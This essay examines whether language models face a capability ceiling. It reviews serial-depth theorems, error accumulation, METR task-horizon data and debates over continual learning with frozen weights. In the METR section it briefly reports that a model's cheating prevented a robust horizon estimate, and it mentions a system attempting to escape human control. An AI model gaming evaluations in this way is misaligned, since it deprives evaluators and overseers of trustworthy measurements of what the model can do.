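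The six weaknesses are also a poor sample of the difficulties AI might face. Anyone who used GPT-3 for an afternoon could notice most of them, and they made it less useful to paying customers, so companies had strong reasons to fix them. For most of the six, someone already had the beginnings of a solution in 2022. InstructGPT used human feedback, step-by-step prompts existed, a model had called Python, and the critic could describe how to pass summaries forward or tell a model what it was. It isn't very surprising that well-funded companies turned these beginnings into products. We can infer much less from their success about an ability that nobody knows how to produce even in crude form.

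## How far can finetuning and scaffolding raise a model's abilities?

The gaps that developers have closed so far can't settle whether the current approach has a ceiling. A proof might, and computer scientists have proved a good deal about what a transformer can and can't compute, but it is easy to read too much into these results as evidence for or against a ceiling.

### One pass through the network

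Suppose each line of a long, unordered list names a road junction and the one junction that its one-way exit leads to. To find where a driver who starts at junction 14 ends up after 1,024 roads, a person with a pencil would look up junction 14, then the junction it leads to, and so on.

A transformer that has to answer in one forward pass can't follow 1,024 roads one per layer, because it has far fewer than 1,024 layers. In principle, it could double the number of roads it covers with each layer. The list gives the destination one road away from each junction. One layer can look up the entry for that destination and record where two roads lead, and the next layer can do the same for four. Ten layers are enough for 1,024 roads, and twenty for about a million. But for any fixed number of layers, some chains are too long, and theorists doubt that a cleverer method would avoid the problem.

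Merrill and Sabharwal proved a general limit of this kind in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022). If the network stores its numbers with a precision that grows only with the logarithm of the input length, one pass can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of constant-depth threshold circuits. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least a certain number of its inputs are 1. The circuits in this class may use many more gates for longer inputs, but the longest path through them must stay the same length. Extra digits don't seem to help, since *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) proves the limit for precision well beyond anything practical.

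The theorem concerns inputs of unlimited length, so it can't show that a network with a hundred layers will fail on a problem of the size that people care about. Most theorists believe that natural problems such as finding a route through one-way streets lie outside TC⁰, but nobody has proved it. A new architecture might not avoid the limit either. Merrill and Sabharwal trace it to parallelism, which also makes it practical to train transformers at enormous scale, and they expect any architecture that scales equally well to face similar restrictions.

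### Pencil and paper

A model that can write before it answers can list the junctions one by one, as the person does. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much this adds for an input of n tokens. If the number of written steps grows only with log n, the model still can't solve the route problem, assuming the usual conjectures hold. If the number grows in proportion to n, the model becomes strictly more powerful. If it can grow as a power of n, the model can solve any problem that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. With no limit on the number of steps, the model can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, according to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026). The proofs typically use the text as the machine's memory. The model records each step of the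 computation in new tokens and looks up those records in later passes.

Generating tokens takes time and money, though. For an input of 10,000 tokens, n² steps means 100 million tokens, which would take more than eleven days at 100 tokens a second. Merrill and Sabharwal think that a polynomial number of passes through a large model is probably intractable in practice.

Looped transformers can reduce how much reasoning a model has to write out. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) reviews proofs that a looped model can reproduce any deterministic chain-of-thought computation in the same number of iterations, and that it can solve strictly more problems when both are limited to a logarithmic number of iterations. But standard transformers using chain of thought can already solve every polynomial-time problem, so a sceptic can't argue that solving those problems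 requires a new architecture.

Scaffolding supplies the memory that a bounded prompt lacks. A deterministic model that reads strings of bounded length is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of possible states. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) connected Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B to a memory that it could read and write. Without changing the weights, he wrote prompts that made the combined system exactly simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program given enough time and memory. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) showed that a model's own output can replace the external memory if the output can be arbitrarily long.

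This result rules out an argument that fixed depth makes some computation impossible for the whole system, "however scaffolded", but it is not cause for alarm. The machine that Schuurmans simulated has 15 states and two symbols, so a 30-row table could replace the 540 billion weights. An old laptop is universal in the same sense, but it could not plan a war.

A theorem about what some transformer could express doesn't rule out the objections that training won't find the right weights with the data that exist and rewards that somebody can compute, or that the system would cost too much to run. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, uses limited serial depth differently, in an argument about what a model can come to understand without changing its weights.

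### Do small errors ruin long jobs?

Deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun has long argued that models which write one token at a time are bound to go wrong eventually. Suppose each step has a probability e of going wrong and the model can't recover from a mistake. The chance of completing n steps without a mistake is then (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 0.1 per cent, that chance is about 37 per cent over 1,000 steps and less than one in 20,000 over 10,000 steps.

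If a check catches 90 per cent of errors and the model repairs every error caught, the effective error rate falls to 0.01 per cent, and the chance of getting through 1,000 steps rises to about 90 per cent. Over 10,000 steps, the chance falls back to 37 per cent. In general, if a check catches a share c of the errors, the model has an even chance of finishing a job of about 0.69/(e(1 − c)) steps. The feasible job is therefore ten times as long when the check catches 90 per cent of errors and a hundred times as long when it catches 99 per cent.

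LeCun's arithmetic is right, and any constant error rate above zero will eventually ruin a long enough job. But the formula gives no reason why the error rate e can't fall further, so it doesn't set a fixed limit on how long a job a model can complete. Better training can lower e, and better checks can catch more of the remaining errors.

The formula also assumes that every step carries the same risk of error, independently of the others, but real errors cluster. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, ran GPT-5 repeatedly on tasks that take human experts between 90 minutes and three hours. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the failures had been spread randomly across the tasks, far more of them would have had mixed results.

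When errors cluster in certain jobs, a model can complete more long jobs at the same average error rate. Suppose it makes no errors on half its jobs and has an error rate of 0.2 per cent per step on the other half. The average is still 0.1 per cent, but the model now completes 57 per cent of 1,000-step jobs instead of 37 per cent, because more of the errors fall in jobs that would have failed anyway. But retrying those jobs doesn't help much, and a second copy of the model, used as a checker, may well have the same blind spot. A test that runs the code isn't subject to the model's misconceptions, which is one reason agents became good at programming before most other tasks.

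### Gains without retraining the whole model

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) tried to compare tool use, prompting methods, scaffolding, ways of choosing among several answers, and ways of generating better training data on one scale. For each, they asked by what factor a developer would have had to increase the original training computation to get the same improvement on a benchmark, and they called this factor the compute-equivalent gain. If a calculator raises a model's score as much as eight times the training computation would have, its gain is 8.

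Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. The finetuning typically cost less than 1 per cent of the original training. These figures are out of date, because the survey predates the large-scale reasoning training described earlier. They were also rough, because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and each gain applies to particular tasks. Two techniques with gains of 5 would not necessarily give a gain of 25 when combined. Still, the survey showed that many people besides the developer can afford to improve a released model, which makes it hard to prove that a model is safe by testing it on the day of release.

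*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a scaffold that stores a long text as a variable in a programming environment instead of putting it in the model's prompt. The prompt contains only a short description of the text, such as its length and opening. The model then writes code that cuts the text into pieces, calls a language model on each piece, and stores the answers in other variables. It can read a small part of the output and revise its code, repeating this until it sets a variable that contains the final answer.

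A copy of the model can also split its own piece further and call more copies. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes such a system as a stack of frames. The running copy reads only the top frame and returns its answer, without the intermediate steps, to the copy that called it.

On one test, GPT-5 had to find all the pairs of entries in a text that met some condition. The text was about 32,000 tokens long, well within GPT-5's context window of 272,000. But a list of 1,000 entries contains 499,500 pairs, and GPT-5 on its own scored 0.1 out of 100. With recursive calls handled by the smaller GPT-5-mini, it scored 58.0 with one level of calls and 76.0 with three, with no change to either model's weights.

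Most of the other gains came from simpler additions. One benchmark has questions about document collections of 6 to 11 million tokens, too long for GPT-5 to read at once. The recursive scaffold scored 91.3, but OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, scored 94.0 when the researchers gave it the documents in a file.

Scaffolding can also spread a model's mistakes. The open-weight model Qwen3-Coder made many more syntax errors than GPT-5. On a task that requires a model to label nearly every line of a text and combine the results, Qwen3-Coder's score fell from 48.0 with one level of calls to 26.0 with two, while GPT-5's held steady. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to additional syntax errors in the sub-calls. This roughly fits the error formula, since adding steps helps a model that usually gets each one right but hurts a model that often doesn't.

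How a problem is split also matters. On a benchmark of long reasoning problems, the scaffold raised GPT-5.2's overall score from 38.7 to 50.6 per cent. Its chess score rose from 36.6 to 93.0, but its mathematics score fell from 26.0 to 5.6. Adding hints on how to break the problems down raised the mathematics score to 32.0 and the overall score to 65.6. So the model could often solve the parts of a problem even when it couldn't work out how to divide the problem itself.

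Finetuning can teach some of that. Zhang and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-8B on 1,000 examples of a larger model working in the scaffold. Its scores on four unrelated long-text benchmarks rose by a median of 28 per cent, and it ran more than three times as fast because it made fewer mistakes.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or bring them out?

If finetuning only brings out abilities a model gained in pretraining, then the base model sets the limit, and careful study of the base model might show how dangerous a finetuned version could get. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025) tested this premise on reinforcement learning with rewards that software can check.

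They gave base models and their trained versions the same problems and counted how many each solved in at least one of k attempts, a measure called pass@k. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. An invented example with two problems shows why the choice of k matters.

| | Success per attempt, problem A | Success per attempt, problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
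|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1% | 1% | 1% | 92% |
| After reinforcement learning | 60% | 0% | 30% | 50% |

With one attempt, the trained model looks thirty times better. With 256 attempts, the base model does better, because training has made the method that solves A much more likely and displaced the one that solves B. Yue and colleagues found this pattern across several model families, sizes and training algorithms. They concluded that every line of reasoning in the trained models was already present in the base models, and that training had narrowed the range of problems the models could solve.

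Whether an ability counts as "present" in a base model depends on how many attempts are allowed. A language model gives every possible token some probability, however small, so with enough attempts it would produce any proof that fits in its output. Yue and colleagues showed that correct answers turned up within a practical number of attempts on the benchmarks they used, but such a number may not be enough for long tasks. On a ten-step task with no checks along the way, a model that gets each step right 10 per cent of the time will succeed in one attempt in ten billion. If it gets each step right 90 per cent of the time, it will succeed in 35 per cent of attempts. Calling this improvement mere elicitation is defensible, but it would still be a concern if the task were dangerous.

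The value of 256 attempts also depends on being able to recognise a good one. An attacker who can test whether code breaks into a test machine may do quite well with a model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts. But 256 laboratory protocols, of which perhaps three would work, hardly help someone who can't tell which ones those are.

However, the finding reflects a real obstacle, which is that reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward can only reinforce successes. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of solving a problem on each of 64 attempts, it will almost certainly fail them all and learn nothing.

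*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a way around this. The researchers sampled many attempts to find the problems at the edge of a base model's ability. They then gave the model guidance from a teacher on problems near or beyond that edge, and used reinforcement learning to make the new methods reliable. This training raised both pass@1 and pass@256 on base models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families.

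It seems fair to say that the teacher supplied the new ideas and reinforcement learning only consolidated them, which would be consistent with the earlier finding. This matters less for the present recipe, which includes both imitation and reinforcement learning, than it does at the frontier, where no better model exists to act as teacher. There a developer would have to rely on human experts or on a series of progressively harder problems, each close enough to the last that the model sometimes succeeds. Pass@k experiments on a fixed set of problems don't measure how far such a series could raise a model's abilities.

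### How long a task can a model finish?

METR's task-length measurements show the combined effect of better base models, finetuning and scaffolding. They don't separate these contributions, but that matters little for this question. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed the 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes in 50 per cent of attempts. METR chose this measure partly because agents seemed to have more trouble stringing many actions together than carrying out any one of them.

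To measure a model's horizon, METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives the model tools and a scaffold and runs it six times on each task. Finally, it fits a curve in which the model's chance of success on a task that takes humans time t is 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵝ), where h is the horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

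A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish much faster. The people METR times start each task without prior context, like a new contractor, so they take longer than someone who knows the project. A model with a two-hour horizon therefore may not be able to replace an employee for two hours.

| Model | METR's figure published | 50 per cent horizon | 95 per cent interval |
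|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | May 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week | |

The figures for the two Opus models come from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. By early March she thought this forecast was much too conservative. The Mythos figure comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The Astra figure comes from a report by The Information, relayed in Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. The Information also reported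 a doubling time of about 3.6 months. According to Cotra, horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025.

The very wide intervals in the table are a sign of saturation. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and it was running out of them. The suite that METR (2026) introduced in January had 228 tasks, 31 of which take people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. Metavert notes that only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer. METR couldn't give a robust figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, which Metavert attributes to the model's cheating.

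METR's assessments of unreleased models came to depend on other evidence. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on the model's abilities. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. For its September assessment of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, the model's developer, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and added a few tests of its own.

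Even where the suite isn't saturated, time horizons are an imprecise measure of ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the 228 tasks with 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for them. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The trend was much more certain than any single horizon, since the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, while a plausible systematic error in the human times would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3.

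METR's data also allow a rough check on the error-accumulation formula. If GPT-5 had a constant risk of failure per minute of human work, a 50 per cent horizon of 137 minutes would imply an 80 per cent horizon of 44 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives the measured 80 per cent horizon as 25 minutes. GPT-5 failed more often on short tasks than a constant risk would predict, and less often on long tasks than its record on short ones would suggest. That fits with clustered errors, where the model fails at some tasks whatever their length.

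It also means that reliability comes slowly. Extending GPT-5's curve to 99 per cent success gives a horizon of about half a minute, although the curve can't be trusted that far out. An unreliable system can still be dangerous if it can try a thousand targets and needs to succeed only once, but a system that tried to escape human control might get only one attempt.

Written reasoning accounts for much of these horizons, as the theory would suggest, but models also do more without it than forecasters expected. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that Astra's 50 per cent horizon without a chain of thought is probably 15 to 40 minutes. The same researchers' earlier median forecast was that such horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028. Astra did especially well on puzzles that need several steps in sequence, including one that, like the list of roads, requires looking up a chain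 of entries. These tests were also close to saturation, so the horizon estimate is imprecise.

### Work that software can't score

The more serious objection to METR's chart is that its tasks are unusually tidy, with clear instructions and a program that checks the result. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark trends with data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal use of AI. He reconstructed an 80 per cent horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model on 1 September. By his calculation, that is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

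The comparison is imperfect, because the 26.7 hours is extrapolated from a composite index of benchmark scores and some of the employees' requests may be impossible for anyone. But these problems are unlikely to fully explain a difference of more than a hundredfold, and METR's own findings also suggest a real gap. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

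In November METR introduced much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

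One would expect the recipe to struggle at about this point, because reinforcement learning needs a score and a program can't check whether a research question was worth asking. Consistent with this, Epoch AI, which tracks trends in the field, found that progress had sped up on measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and warned that progress on other tasks might not have sped up in the same way. A developer can still pay experts to grade this work, but they are slow and expensive, they disagree with each other, and the results of some decisions take years to appear.

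## Can a model with fixed weights keep learning?

People get better at hard-to-score work by doing it for years. A language model's weights stay the same while people use it, so whatever it works out in a conversation is lost afterwards unless software saves the text. Steven Byrnes argued in March 2026 that saved text is a poor substitute for changing the weights. His is the most developed argument that the current approach has a limit, although he warned readers not to conclude from it that language models are stupid or can't scale to superintelligence.

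Byrnes distinguishes keeping track of information from building new knowledge. A longer prompt or a searchable archive helps a model keep track of information. A person builds knowledge over 20 years in a career, and Byrnes doubts that any set of notes could give a 15-year-old the same knowledge.

### Imitating a learner

Byrnes begins with the deep Q-network, a program from 2013 that learned to play Atari games. It started with random weights and had no expert to copy. As it played, an update rule changed its weights so that it chose better moves. Suppose a developer records such a program learning the game Breakout over a million steps and trains a transformer to predict each of its moves. The developer then freezes the transformer's weights and lets it play on from where the record stops. Byrnes predicts that, even with a prompt long enough to hold every move, the transformer won't keep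 improving over the next ten million moves to the point where it plays in ways the recorded program never did.

The teacher improved through millions of updates to its weights, each building on the ones before. To continue that process, the frozen transformer would have to use its activations, the temporary numbers a network computes during a forward pass, to work out the effect of further updates. A perfect predictor that could test every possible program against the record would find the teacher's own learning algorithm and run it. Byrnes doesn't believe a trained transformer could do this with any realistic amount of compute. He argues that, in practice, the only way to find out what millions of updates would do is to perform them, which means the developer has to run a learning algorithm instead of relying on the transformer to imitate one.

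He accepts that a model can imitate a few weight updates within its prompt. Models also complete long software tasks, but he argues that someone who had read two billion lines of code could finish one of METR's eight-hour tasks without learning anything, just by recombining what they already knew.

Commenters offered evidence that networks can imitate learning itself. One cited an experiment in which a network was trained on records of another program learning a fairly basic control task. The network reached high scores much sooner than the program had. Byrnes replied that the records probably included later and better attempts, so the network could have learned a good strategy without learning how to learn. The commenter agreed that they had misread the chart. A clean test would cut off the training records while the program was still mediocre and check whether the network surpassed it.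 Another commenter trained a small recurrent network to imitate a simple rule for learning which of several slot machines pays best. The training runs lasted 50 steps, but the network kept learning until step 100. A network can therefore imitate a learning rule in a very simple case, but it is still unclear whether one could imitate anything as rich as a scientist's education.

Byrnes framed this as a limit of imitation learning. One commenter objected that the limit, if it exists, applies to transformers regardless of how they are trained. The commenter's version matters more here because current models are also trained with reinforcement learning.

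### A model that has never seen a matrix

Byrnes imagines a developer who removes from a model's training text all linear algebra (the mathematics of vectors and matrices) and everything derived from it. The developer then puts linear algebra textbooks in the prompt and asks hard questions that the books don't answer directly. Byrnes strongly predicts that the model would fail.

The subject's concepts build on one another, so a reader can't understand eigenvectors without matrix multiplication, or matrix multiplication without matrices. A student also finds the books unintelligible at first, but after some weeks her brain has changed and she reads the same sentences differently. The model's weights stay the same from the first token to the last. It has to process the books anew on every forward pass, with the same number of layers, and within a pass an early layer can't use the results of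 a later one. Byrnes concludes that if understanding eigenvectors takes more consecutive steps than the layers allow, the model will never understand them, however much it writes.

He thought several observations fitted this view. Companies spend billions of dollars a year on pretraining data. Some people doing very original work report that models get confused and fall back on familiar ideas. Models also have more trouble with unusual private software than with the kinds common on the internet. These observations are suggestive, but companies would pay for good data even if models learned well from prompts, because relearning a subject in every conversation is expensive. The reports of confusion also predate GPT-6 Astra.

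Nobody had run the linear algebra experiment when Byrnes wrote, and nobody appears to have published a run of it since.

### What the commenters replied

The longest exchange was with a reader who agreed the models of the time would fail the test but thought larger ones might pass. The reader pointed out that a model can build up its understanding of the books over several passes. It can write down what its last layers have computed, for example a sentence explaining a matrix as a kind of transformation, and that sentence becomes input to the first layers on the next pass. The vectors the network stores for the sentence would then serve much the same purpose as updated weights, because they would be available on every later pass.

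Byrnes answered that the textbooks already contain such sentences. A model's notes are in effect more textbook material, and the network processes them with the same layers and no more prior knowledge than before. Some textbooks are better than others, but he claimed that no text could explain eigenvectors within a single forward pass to a model that had never encountered linear algebra.

The reader agreed that this would settle the matter if true, but doubted that it was. The reader thought reinforcement learning could reward a model for writing explanations suited to its own early layers, for noticing when it was confused, and for trying another explanation when one failed. This might be messy and extremely inefficient, but so was the human discovery of linear algebra. Byrnes's answer about textbooks applies here too, since a frozen network must understand even an excellent explanation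 in one pass. The reader also conceded that reinforcement learning might be too inefficient, in which case developers would need a method designed for continual learning.

The theorems on serial depth don't establish Byrnes's claim. He accepts that a transformer can carry out any computation if it writes enough intermediate steps, but replies that a model could follow those steps without understanding them. But it isn't obvious that each pass has to understand eigenvectors to contribute something useful. To multiply two matrices, a model can find the rule in the book and apply it to one row and one column at a time. Choosing the right rule for an unfamiliar problem is much harder, and a page of rules may well not replace long familiarity there. Only an experiment can show whether a model can break that choice into small steps too.

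Another commenter, who found Byrnes mostly convincing, asked what would change if the first layer could read the last layer's output from the previous token, as in the Full-bandwidth transformer. The weights would then need to contain only a rule for learning, and the activations could hold what the model had learned. Byrnes said that a similar design could do this in principle if its internal state were large enough. But he thought that training would never produce such a rule in practice, and that running it would take many orders of magnitude too much compute.

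The reply most relevant to risk was that automating AI research may not require anything as deep as learning linear algebra from scratch. Statistics, deep learning and performance engineering already have well-developed concepts, which models learn in pretraining, and a lot of useful research needs few new ones. The reader who made this point wasn't sure that Byrnes disagreed. Byrnes's explanation of the eight-hour software tasks suggests he could accept much of it, because he grants that recombining known ideas can achieve a lot. His own example of what frozen models can't do, creating whole new fields of science through a century of work in a sealed data centre, is far more demanding.

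### The nearest experiments

Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026), in *LittleLearner*, came closest to the linear algebra test. They filtered web text down to 88 billion tokens of American elementary-school material, aiming to exclude everything taught after grade 5. They then trained a model with 5 billion weights on this material and another of the same size on unfiltered text. On grade 8 mathematics, LittleLearner solved fewer than half as many problems as the other model, even with 1,024 attempts at each. Putting three worked solutions for each type of problem in the prompt helped a little with elementary problems and not at all with harder ones. Written explanations made no difference.

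Byrnes would expect these prompts to fail. But reinforcement learning on problems from all grades improved results on the harder mathematics no more than reinforcement learning on elementary problems alone, so changing the weights in this way didn't help much either. The problem may have been that the model was small and learned badly by any method. Li and colleagues note that learning from a prompt may be weaker at this size than in the largest models. The prompts also gave only three worked solutions, far less material than a textbook contains.

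Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) tested in *Nothing from Something* whether a language model could discover zero, and found that changing its weights helped. They trained networks no larger than GPT-2 on sums such as 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13, leaving out every problem with zero as a term or as the answer. The networks then failed on problems that contained zero, but improved substantially after training on tens or hundreds of examples. Earlier training on ordinary language roughly halved the number of examples they needed. This fits Byrnes's view of where learning happens, but the frozen networks had no explanation of zero to read, so they had to invent the concept, which is harder than learning it from a book.

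*In-Context Algebra* (2025) gives some evidence for the other side. It describes transformers trained on sequences in which each symbol stands for an element of a finite group, a set with a rule for combining any two elements. The symbols change meaning between sequences, so the network has to infer their meanings from the examples in its prompt. The trained networks could do this with fixed weights, even for groups that weren't in their training data. However, they had been trained on exactly this kind of puzzle, and a single combination rule is much shallower than a textbook's chain of concepts.

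Models trained only on old text could provide another version of the test. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a model with 13 billion weights trained on nothing written after 1930, so its training text could cover linear algebra but not computer programming. Boing Boing's *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930* (2026) reports that the researchers showed the model a few Python programs and asked it to write others. In one task, they gave it code that encrypts a message by shifting its letters and asked for code to decrypt it. This requires little more than reversing the shift, so even a correct answer would be weak evidence that the model could learn a whole subject. The model couldn't take Byrnes's test anyway, because its context window is only 2,048 tokens, or a few pages of a textbook, according to its download page, *talkie 1930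 13b base hf*.

### Notes instead of new weights

The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that an agent that learns nothing in Byrnes's sense might still get better at its job by keeping good notes. Its proposal builds on the files that coding agents already keep. At the end of each task, a model would write short memories that go into every later prompt, such as which language a company prefers, and longer documentation for later copies to search.

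The essay estimates how long this could last. If the context window holds a million tokens and a task needs 500,000 of them, the other 500,000 are free for memories. Ten tasks a day, each adding 1,000 tokens of memories, would use 10,000 tokens a day. The space would then fill in 50 days. At 1,000 tokens a day, it would fill in 500 days.

By then the developer may have released a new model, which takes over the notes and shortens them. General ability improves with each generation, and the notes carry over knowledge specific to one job. A comment under the essay adds that notes published on the web can enter the next model's training data and so affect its weights.

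The essay also offers an untested idea for training models to write better notes. After a task, a fresh copy of the model would attempt other tasks with the notes in its prompt, and the reward would depend on how well it did, minus a penalty for long notes. Some of the tasks would be unrelated, so that the model would learn when to ignore its notes. The essay's estimate of 50 days is about how much text fits in the prompt, so it doesn't answer Byrnes's objection that the model may not understand the text.

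*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures how much agents with fixed weights learn from experience. It includes series of related problems in six fields, including software engineering, disease forecasting and poker. The series contain hidden patterns that an agent can discover only by working through the problems. In one series, the agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure column names, where some prices are in cents and others in dollars. It scores higher if it uses fewer queries. Halfway through, the researchers reorganise the database, so some of what the agent has learned becomes false.

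They ran every system both with its accumulated experience and with a fresh start on each problem. The normalised gain is (a − b)/(m − b), where a is the average score with experience, b is the average without it and m is the maximum possible score. A system that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has a gain of 25 per cent.

| How the system remembers | Model | Gain | Cost of a full run |
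|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code, with automatic summaries | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Mem0, which retrieves stored memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Whole history in the prompt | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| The model's own notes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| ACE, an evolving "playbook" | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
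| The model's own notes | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Keeping the full history worked better than relying on the models' own notes with both models, but Mem0 matched the full history's gain on GPT-5.4. Asawa and colleagues therefore slightly overstate their results when they conclude that keeping the history works better than dedicated memory systems. Agents often stuck to an early mistake even after feedback that their answers were wrong, and no system learned much in a series of epidemiological studies.

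A gain of 25 per cent is a share of a maximum that perhaps no learner could reach, so it doesn't mean the models learned a quarter of what a person would. The models also predate Astra. Still, *Prosaic Continual Learning* relies on notes as the substitute, and in mid-2026 models wrote them badly enough to lose useful experience.

### Putting new knowledge into the weights

Developers are also trying to update a model's weights while it is in use. A model that kept changing like this would fall outside the current approach. But if such updating turns out to be easy to add, a limit on what models with fixed weights can do won't offer much protection.

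One such method is Doc-to-LoRA, which the company Sakana AI published in February 2026. It builds on LoRA, a form of finetuning that saves computing resources by adding a small set of new weights and leaving the rest unchanged. In Doc-to-LoRA, a second network reads a document and produces the added weights at once, without the usual training. When a commenter cited the method against Byrnes, Byrnes liked the idea but said it was not the kind of open-ended learning he had in mind.

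The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes two designs by Google researchers. Titans has a memory module that takes a small training step when the input is surprising. Hope updates different parts of the network at different speeds, so the fast parts can learn new material and the slow parts can retain it. In one experiment, models learned to translate two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. A model that relied on its prompt lost its ability to translate the first language after learning the second, while a version with three levels of updated memory kept nearly all of it.

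These experiments were small. The largest Titans model had 760 million weights, and the largest Hope model trained from scratch had 1.3 billion. Cost is another problem. Companies save money by running many customers' requests through the same weights together, which would be hard if each customer's copy had learned something different.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight ways of updating a model, mostly on Qwen3-8B, and finds that none works well for every kind of change. In one experiment the model learned to use tools, then to answer financial questions, then biology questions. A method that rewrites the model's instructions raised its financial score by almost 40 per cent, but nearly all of this gain disappeared during the biology stage. Self-distillation, which trains the model on new material while keeping it close to its earlier behaviour, was the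 only method to finish with all three scores at or above their starting levels.

The same method, self-distillation, did badly when facts changed. The researchers trained the model on facts that had changed between successive monthly copies of Wikipedia, 500 at a time. The model's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reinforcement learning against the correct answers did better, and raised the score on the changed facts by an average of 1.6 points out of 100.

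Other measurements show similar trade-offs. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) reports that models that learned more new answers from recent text also forgot more old ones. The numbers were nearly equal, though some models gained more answers than they forgot. *RAG or Learning?* (2026) tested models on events from 2024 and 2025 and found that existing methods have difficulty keeping a model's understanding coherent as the facts change.

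*Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* introduces ImprintBench, a benchmark that generates questions from news, changes to programming libraries and individual users' changing preferences. The questions cover six abilities, including replacing an outdated belief, combining a new fact with older knowledge, and recognising gaps in knowledge. Systems that look information up and systems that retrain on it both failed in systematic ways. Learning facts like these is far easier than learning a new branch of mathematics, so even the easier form of continual learning remains unsolved.

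### Training on the model's own conclusions

A model could in principle teach itself by working out new ideas and then training on them. Byrnes doubts that a closed group of language models could invent useful concepts and add them to its own weights this way. Self-training could lock in mistakes. If nothing outside the model checks its conclusions, it will train on the bad ones as readily as the good ones, and the next version will start from those errors. A mistake in the weights is also much harder to find than one in written notes, which a person can delete.

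The financial part of *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* shows how an unreliable signal can do this. The model had to predict from a company's annual report whether its shares would rise over the next 30 days, an outcome that depends heavily on luck. Reinforcement learning made its predictions worse for both past and future years, probably because it rewarded guesses that happened to come true. Self-distillation raised accuracy on future years to about 62 per cent, so using a model as its own teacher doesn't always lock in errors, although that model was also learning from how the shares had actually moved.

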